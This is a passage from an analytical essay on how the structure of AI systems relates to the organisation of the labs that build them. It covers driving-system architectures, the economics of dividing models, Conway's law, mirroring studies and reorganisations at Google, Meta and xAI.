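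Elluswamy argued that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define well. A car should wait for birds that are about to cross the road, but it can go round them if they are only standing there. A perception module would need a category for what the birds intend, and engineers would have to foresee every such category. He also said it is hard to write human values into a program. To avoid a large puddle, a driver might briefly use the opposite lane if it is clearly empty, which requires weighing one small risk against another. He explicitly cited Sutton's lesson about scaling in support of the design. Tesla's network can also produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space, that help engineers understand and debug it.

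In December 2025, Waymo, which Alphabet owns, presented its system as better than either a purely end-to-end or a purely modular design. Its components pass each other learned lists of numbers, and gradients can flow through all the components during training, much as in Tesla's network. But the system also produces a structured description of the scene, including objects, their properties and the road layout. Waymo uses this description to check the system's output, train and evaluate the system, and run simulations. A separate layer in the car checks each path the learned planner proposes.

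So the two companies disagree less about training than is usually claimed, and more about how much structure to keep for checking the result. Waymo's engineers can, in principle, tighten a rule in the checking layer without retraining the planner, so that layer could have a separate owner. The jointly trained components can't be changed independently in this way. Simulation can also change separately. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates artificial camera and lidar data for situations too rare to collect on the road.

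The two companies' safety records can't show which architecture is better, because human drivers supervised most of the miles Tesla reports for its system, while Waymo's main safety figures come from cars with nobody at the wheel. Suppose a supervised system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, so it crashes once every million miles. An unsupervised system that makes a dangerous error every 500,000 miles, and crashes each time, would crash twice as often despite making one-fiftieth as many errors.

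The companies also drive on different mixtures of roads and count crashes differently. Even a perfect adjustment for this would leave other differences. Waymo uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, relies more on detailed maps, and operates in areas it has chosen and prepared. If its cars prove safer, any of these could be the reason. No public comparison of the two companies comes close to a fair test, which would give two systems the same sensors, data, computing budget and routes, and change only their internal structure.

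### When division should pay

Frequent updates to one domain are the clearest commercial reason to divide a model. Let u be the number of updates a developer makes before it replaces the base model, s the saving on each, F the one-off cost of interfaces and tests, q the number of tokens served, and c the extra cost of serving each token. Division saves money if

u × s > F + q × c

Suppose dividing a model costs $200,000 up front, saves $100,000 on each update, and adds $1 per million tokens to the cost of serving it. Over five updates, the developer saves $500,000. If users need 100 billion tokens in that time, the added costs come to $300,000, so dividing the model saves $200,000 overall. If they need a trillion, the added costs come to $1.2 million, and retraining a single model would be cheaper. BAR has this trade-off because it makes updates cheaper but produces a larger model.

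A division like FlexOlmo's can be worth having when owners can't pool their data, even if training on the same amount of pooled data would give a better model. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to share its records can't contribute to an ordinary joint training run, so the realistic alternative to a separate expert is a model without those records.

Dividing a system can be worthwhile when customers have different access rights, even if a single model would perform better for everyone. One GRAM run, for example, can serve customers with many different combinations of permissions. If every customer has the same permissions, the developer needs only one version and this advantage disappears.

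Parts that change at different rates should also be separated, for much the same reason Parnas gave for hiding decisions likely to change. A shop's prices may change every hour and its returns policy every few months, while the grammar of its customers' language hardly changes. The shop should keep its prices in a database that the model queries and its returns policy in a document or prompt. Updating either one then requires no training, and the people who set prices don't have to wait for the people who train models.

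## How does the organisation of an AI lab shape what it builds?

A company may divide a system along the boundaries between its existing teams, whether or not dividing it there is worthwhile. The company's structure may therefore explain some of the boundaries in AI systems better than engineering or cost does.

### Conway's argument

Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that any organisation that designs a system will produce a copy of its own communication structure. Two parts of a working system can exchange information only if their designers agreed how, and the designers of parts that exchange nothing had nothing to agree on. A diagram of the parts and their connections should therefore have the same shape as a diagram of the design teams and their conversations.

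In one of Melvin Conway's examples, a research company had eight people to write two compilers and assigned five to COBOL and three to ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases, and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Managers have to form teams before anyone understands the problem well, and Conway thought this rules out some designs because the people who would need to talk to each other have no way to do so. Large projects make this worse. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 possible lines of communication and a hundred have 4,950. Managers restrict who talks to whom so that people can get work done, and the design breaks up where communication is restricted. Managers still have a reason to add people if their prestige depends on the size of their budget.

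Conway says the Harvard Business Review rejected his paper because he had not proved his thesis. His argument does have a gap, because it assumes that parts affect each other only through connections that somebody designed. This gap matters a lot for language models, since two teams' work can interact in a trained model even if the teams have never spoken. At OpenAI, the word "goblin" spread from the Nerdy personality to the rest of ChatGPT, although nobody had designed a connection between them. Conway's law should therefore describe the software around a model much better than it describes the weights.

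### What 142 studies found

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether organisational ties occur where technical work is interdependent. The ties were mostly regular communication, a shared location or a common employer. Some studies tested only whether the ties matched the technical interdependence, a match the paper calls mirroring. Others tested whether organisations did better when there was mirroring.

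| Studies | Support mirroring | Partial mirroring | Contradict mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industries: do the patterns match? | 35 | 11 | 4 |
| Firms and industries: does matching work better? | 31 | 20 | 19 |
| Open collaborative projects: do the patterns match? | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Open collaborative projects: does matching work better? | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The paper gives 64 as the total for the second row, but that row's categories add up to 70, which also fits the overall count of 142.

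Mirroring is common inside firms, but the case for recommending it is much weaker. In six of the 19 contrary results, a mirrored organisation did badly, usually because it had adapted so closely to one design that it couldn't respond to a different one. Makers of the machines that print circuits onto chips had this problem when competitors rearranged the same components in a new way. In the other 13, unmirrored organisations did well.

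The 20 cases of partial mirroring all did well too. Most were firms that divided the tasks but kept knowledge of the parts they had handed over. Colfer and Baldwin suspect the record is perfect because management scholars often choose to study successful firms.

Ten firms did badly after what the review calls premature modularisation. They divided the work as if the parts were independent, then discovered connections they hadn't known about. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier written specifications for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies started again with face-to-face meetings and daily phone calls.

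An AI lab could easily make the same mistake. It might give code and maths to separate teams and discover only when merging their specialist models that the models conflict, as some of Cohere's did.

Firms can also build systems that are more modular than their own structure encourages. Colfer and Baldwin argue that modular designs don't arise naturally within a firm, because people who share an office and an employer can easily build connections between their parts. Netscape's browser code was so tangled that outside volunteers rejected it, and the company deliberately had a team rebuild it with the same functions and modularity as the main goal.

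### Open-source and commercial software

To study whether organisation affects design, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, compared pairs of programs that do the same job. In each pair, a large, scattered community of volunteers wrote one program and a small, close-knit team wrote the other. Comparing different products can't easily show the effect of organisation, because a database and a spreadsheet may need different structures whoever writes them.

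They measured coupling by propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect. In their illustration, a program has six parts. A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F can affect E, then C, then A. If each part also counts as affecting itself, changes can spread in 15 of the 36 possible pairs, so the propagation cost is 15/36, or about 42%. If C stopped using E, only 11 pairs would remain and the cost would fall to about 31%, although four of the five direct links would be unchanged.

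| Type of program | Volunteer community | Close-knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, closer in size | Linux (another version), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

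The community's program was less tightly coupled for all five types of program. If the kind of organisation made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. The paper describes differences of up to a factor of eight, but the largest within any pair is about a factor of six.

Gnumeric has by far the highest propagation cost of the community programs. One person had made almost 40% of its recorded changes, and four people had made about 70%. For the Apache web server, which has a propagation cost below 1%, the four most active people had made less than a quarter of the changes. So the community program with the most tangled design came from an organisation that worked much like a small company. MacCormack and colleagues point out that the tangled design could also have discouraged other people from joining.

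That uncertainty applies to the whole comparison. Scattered volunteers may write modular programs because they rarely talk, or founders may choose a modular design to attract volunteers. Volunteers may also ignore projects that are hard to work on, so only the modular ones grow large. The sample is small, and many of the community programs started later, when more people understood what such a program needed.

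These results need not conflict with the review, in which most studies of open projects found no mirroring, because the two compare different things. MacCormack and colleagues tested whether a loosely organised group produces a loosely connected program. Many of the reviewed studies tested whether particular people keep to particular parts of the program, and in open projects they often don't. A volunteer can read any file, change it, run the program and undo the change if it causes trouble. Colfer and Baldwin describe this as coordinating through the shared product instead of through conversation.

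Developers can coordinate through a language model much less than programmers can through code. They can't read the weights to see what the maths team added, and trying out a change may take a training run. If two teams' work interacts in ways they can't see in the model, they probably have to talk to each other more than programmers do.

### Small teams at the centre

In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, describes how frontier labs organise training. His account is based partly on off-the-record conversations with the labs' leaders. He says that the core modelling teams stay small even as the companies grow, and that labs can add separate teams only where the work doesn't have to be designed together with the model.

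Labs can easily give separate teams the work of collecting data and writing evaluations, along with many product decisions. Large labs may also put the model's character, or the versions they sell through an API, under different teams from the one that develops post-training methods. The final choices of architecture and pretraining data are harder to divide, because someone has to fit every proposed improvement into a few large runs a year. Lambert says that adding people to this step seems impossible. Post-training, by contrast, can take in improvements more or less continuously.

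Several of the failures he lists begin with ownership. Teams push their way into a company's most important project to defend their territory, or managers include a colleague's work in the final model so that the colleague has contributed something. Senior directors may refuse to release a model until it includes results they demanded. An organisation can do a lot of good small-scale research and still fail to combine it.

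More than 20 people worked on Lambert's own project, a set of post-trained models called Tülu 3, from mid-July to November 2024. They evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints and tracked around ten evaluations. A frontier lab tracks hundreds, and Lambert says good practice for managing that many is far from established. He thinks two to four engineers could now apply the Tülu 3 methods, because repeating documented work takes much less effort than inventing it.

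Interconnects is useful evidence of what experienced people in the field believe, but it can't establish which structures work. Readers can't check the conversations or learn which labs they came from. Lambert also infers from the pace of releases that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google have healthy cultures, so it would be circular to then explain their success by their culture. A lab that failed despite having a small core team and good communication would be an important counterexample, but people have little reason to describe one in public.

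### Who had a title

Published credits are a second source on how labs divide the work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) assigns contributors to areas and gives many of them titles. Google's *Gemini* (2023) also names leads by area. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names no leads and lists people alphabetically by first name. It separates core contributors, who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, from contributors who worked on it for at least a fifth.

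| Part of the work | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Leads for sourcing pretraining data and for human data | Leads for data and for human data |
| Training software and hardware | Separate leads for throughput, uptime, hardware correctness and more | Leads for infrastructure and for the codebase |
| Kinds of input | Leads for vision and long context | Leads for text, vision and audio |
| Post-training | Leads for alignment, the reward model and code | Leads for fine-tuning, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning |
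| Safety behaviour | Two leads for refusals and model safety | One lead for safety |

Most of these titles cover a stage of the work, a supply of data or a piece of software. A few cover something the finished model does, such as refusing a request, so at least someone is there to argue for that behaviour. But the person in charge of refusals worked on the same weights as everyone else on the list, and the title doesn't show whether that person could have stopped a change to the reward model that made refusals worse.

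The Gemini report also calls the project a cross-Google effort and names several parts of the company that took part, including Google Research, Cloud and the Bard team. No one has identified divisions in the model's weights that match these departments, although a simple reading of Conway's law would predict them. The software and data pipelines may have such divisions.

### Reorganisations at Google, Meta and xAI

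Companies usually give their reasons when they reorganise, and those reasons show what their leaders thought was wrong.

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google merges its Brain team with DeepMind | Faster progress from combining talent and computing power |
| April 2024 | Google moves model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind | Concentrating compute-intensive work in one place |
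| October 2024 | Google moves the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind | Better feedback, faster deployment and more efficient post-training |
| May 2025 | Meta splits its generative AI group into a products team and a team for the underlying models | More ownership, with fewer and more explicit dependencies |
| August 2025 | Meta divides its new Superintelligence Labs into groups for training, research, products and infrastructure | Organising around the areas it considers critical |
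| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, sparing the group that trains its largest models | Fewer conversations needed for each decision |
| February 2026 | xAI forms four teams, for the Grok chatbot, coding, image and video generation, and software agents | Speed of execution |

Google consolidated its AI teams three times. In 2024 it also moved its responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to put them closer to where the models are built. That move would have been less necessary if safety were easy to add from outside through a stable interface.

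Of these companies, Meta came closest to stating the aim of separate ownership, with its split in May 2025. It put the people who train the model and the people who build products with it in separate groups. But Meta announced Superintelligence Labs little more than a month later, so the split didn't last long enough to show whether it worked. The October cuts apply Conway's arithmetic about pairs of people, because Alexandr Wang, who ran the labs, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

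xAI divided its staff mostly by product, which gives each team a clear result to answer for. It doesn't settle who decides on a base model that several products may share. Elon Musk wrote in March 2026 that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it, so the four-team structure may also have been short-lived.

None of this proves that the old structures caused the problems. Leaders give reasons for reorganising that staff and investors will accept, and a company that is behind its competitors may reorganise because it needs to show that it is acting. Still, Google and Meta both kept model training concentrated while they changed the organisational boundaries around it, as one would expect if Lambert's account is right.

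### Why labs resist dividing the model

An owner who can't test changes to a component doesn't fully control it, and in most labs the tests draw on one pool of processors. Interconnects names available compute as the main limit on training projects. Separate ownership is therefore more practical for components that can be tested with little compute. The Tülu 3 team ran about 80% of its experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, normally in less than a day, so a data owner could try an idea without using much of the shared pool. A pretraining change that shows its effect only at full size has to be included in one of the few large runs, and someone other than its owner decides which changes are included.

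The data mixture is hard to divide because its shares add up to 100%. Suppose code makes up 20% of the training text and maths 10%. If the code team gets its share raised to 30% and the rest shrinks in proportion, maths falls to 8.75%, so the maths team loses an eighth of its share without having done anything. No team can own its share independently in a joint run of fixed length, so the lab needs a central decision or a bargaining process that amounts to one.

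A single release also ties the teams' schedules together. If the tool-use team needs two more weeks, either everyone waits or its work misses the release. Lambert advises labs to train fewer, more capable models on a fixed schedule, because shipping a model for every improvement spreads people too thinly. This is sensible when each release means retesting the entire model, but it removes one of the main benefits of separate ownership, which is that each team can ship when it is ready.

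Credit then depends on getting work into that release. For example, the maths team might have a dataset that raises the maths score by 4 points but lowers the scores for code, writing and safety by 2 points each. Using it makes the model worse overall but improves the team's own measure, and the team's members may need a contribution to the flagship model for their next promotion. This can go wrong without anyone being dishonest, because the team sees a real gain while the losses are spread over three other teams, each with only a small reason to object.

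Separate modules would reduce the fighting over what goes into the shared weights, because each team would have its own module to show for its work. But a lab with twelve specialist teams will probably build twelve specialist modules, even if eight would make a better model. Conway thought the most common cause of badly designed systems was an existing design organisation that needed something to do.

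Secrecy keeps a lab's teams apart, but it can also hide information they need to work on separate components. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which staff could know about sensitive projects, and that people working on its o1 model had to check that colleagues were cleared before discussing it in shared offices. Parnas's information hiding conceals only what other teams have no need to know. A lab, however, keeps secret whatever a competitor would most like to learn, such as a training method or a data mixture, and another team may need exactly that to understand why its own scores have changed. The firms in Colfer and Baldwin's review that divided tasks while sharing knowledge did well, but secrecy restricts that sharing.

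Cohere is the main public example of a developer that organised in the other direction, because it thought that merging suited its decentralised teams. A reader commenting on Interconnects goes further and suggests that the single, undivided model may be temporary. The reader argues that if teams could train parts in parallel and combine them with a separately trained router, results might depend less on a lab's exact structure and the character of a few leaders.

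Cohere's experience only partly supports this. Central decisions became fewer and came later, but someone still had to set each model's share in the merge and run the final polishing.

### Which way the cause runs

Mirroring alone doesn't show whether the organisation shaped the technology or the reverse. Colfer and Baldwin trace the idea to two writers who reached it independently in the late 1960s with opposite explanations. Conway argued that an organisation's lines of communication limit its designs. The sociologist James Thompson argued that the tasks come first, and that a sensible organisation groups the people whose tasks depend on each other most. Colfer and Baldwin's review found examples of both. In all seven of its descriptive industry studies, the technology became more modular first, and the industry then broke up into more specialised firms. At Netscape, by contrast, managers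 changed the design to suit the volunteers they hoped to attract.

Both explanations are plausible for AI labs, but they probably apply to different boundaries. An organisation can easily divide a harness, a set of environments or a serving system to match its teams, because programmers write the interfaces. Inside the weights, one team's training can damage another's work whatever the organisation chart looks like, so the technology has more influence on the organisation there. Small core teams look like a response to this problem.

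Specialist training is easy to misread as evidence of how a lab is organised. Cohere recommends it partly because it suits independent teams, while DeepSeek's stated reason was that it avoids losses in performance. Someone who saw only the two designs might conclude that both companies have decentralised teams, but would have no evidence of that for DeepSeek.

Dates would help show whether a lab's structure drives its designs or its training method drives its structure. If structure drives design, a change in the training method should follow a reorganisation within a release or two. If the method drives structure, labs that adopt merging or distillation for technical reasons should start giving domains to separate teams afterwards. Testing this would require dated organisation charts and training recipes from several labs, including unsuccessful ones. Reorganisations with an outside cause,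 such as an acquisition or a leader's sudden departure, would be the most informative, because nobody would have chosen them to suit a new training method.

A lab could make a comparison like the one MacCormack and colleagues made with software. With six specialists, it could build six merges that each leave one out, and record which of the other five domains' scores change by more than chance would explain. That tests 30 possible dependencies. If 12 of them (40%) were real, the lab could check whether the teams in those 12 cases talk to each other more than the teams in the other 18.

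A match would be ordinary mirroring, and the lab would still need dates to learn what caused it. A mismatch would be immediately useful because it would identify teams that affect each other's work but have no regular way to discuss it. Cohere has already run leave-one-out merges to find conflicting specialists, so the technical half of this comparison is feasible. The other half needs only a record of who talks to whom, which only the labs have.
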